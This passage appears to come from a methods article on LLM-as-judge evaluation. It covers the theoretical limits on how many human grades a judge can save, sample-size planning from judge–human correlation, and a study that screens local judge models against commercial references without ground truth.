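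*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. A judge that passes everything reaches this accuracy but saves no human grades. The best possible judge with the same accuracy catches all 10 bad outputs but also fails 10 good ones. Half of its failing verdicts are then wrong, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human grade counts as much as 1.8 would without the judge.

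The condition often holds for the newest and strongest systems, because there may be no better model to judge them. It may not hold for a weak system or for a task that is easier to check than to do. In tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

They also showed that high agreement with people doesn't make a judge's raw pass rate trustworthy. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs, its pass rate can still be 10 points too high for one system and 10 points too low for another. Without human grades to correct it, the judge could rank two systems wrongly even if their true pass rates differ by nearly 20 points.

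The limit doesn't apply to the 16 medical summaries, because the lenient prompt's accuracy (81%) is higher than the share of summaries that are good (69%). The savings are still small. With the lenient prompt's correlation of 0.56, 16 human grades would be worth about 23, compared with about 21 for the strict prompt's 0.49. If the only goal is to estimate the pass rate, choosing the better of these two prompts is worth about two human grades.

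Reducing the number of human grades further requires a much higher correlation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives formulas for planning such a study. To match the precision of 200 human grades with a judge whose $\rho^2$ is 0.70, a team needs 65 human grades and 2,000 judged outputs. More judged outputs could lower the number of human grades to 60 but no further, because the minimum is $200(1-\rho^2)$. For the lenient prompt, that minimum would be 137. A $\rho^2$ of 0.70 requires a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than any judge reached in Ahlqvist and colleagues' comparison. If the team estimates $\rho^2$ from the grades it used to choose the judge, selection bias will inflate the estimate and the team will plan for too few human grades.

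### Screening judges without human grades

A team can reject some judges before a person grades anything. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), using two small models that coach dental hygiene students. They wanted a judge that could run on their own hardware and had three candidates: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B-it and Granite-4.2-30B. They used two stronger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as references. All five scored the coaches' answers on seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

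The researchers started with simple checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale, and judges that gave every answer the same score. The check for constant scores would also have caught the deleted rubric in Wahi's report.

The researchers then checked whether each local judge's rankings of about 400 answers matched those of the two commercial judges as closely as the commercial judges' rankings matched each other. Granite's correlations were clearly lower on six of the seven qualities, so they dropped it. They kept Qwen and Gemma, which each fell clearly short on only one. This doesn't show that either is as good as the commercial judges. On relevance, for example, the interval for Gemma's correlation ran from 0.36 below the commercial judges' correlation with each other to 0.01 above it.

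A natural experiment supports the decision to drop Granite. One coach produced 35 answers that hit the length limit, nearly all of them ending in repeated, unrelated or invented text. The other four judges rated these answers 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than complete ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite's ratings hardly changed (0.98 against 0.99). Any team could run a similar test without human grades by deliberately damaging a few good outputs.

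In DeShong and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag 39 answers for invented claims, while each of the other judges was alone in flagging between 2 and 15. GPT-6.1 Sol may have flagged answers too readily, or it may have caught errors that the rest missed. The researchers had no expert grades to tell which, and plan to include these answers in an expert review. They also couldn't use agreement between judges to measure accuracy, because judges can make the same mistakes.

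Screening could make a later selection with human grades much more reliable. In the earlier pool of 20 candidates, where one was better than the rest, first screening out 15 of the weaker ones would raise the chance of finding the best one from 20% to 48% with 16 grades. But this works only if the best candidate survives the screening. If a team wanted examiner A's reading of the Thai bar examination's rules, which few of the models shared, screening by agreement could remove the judge the team needed.
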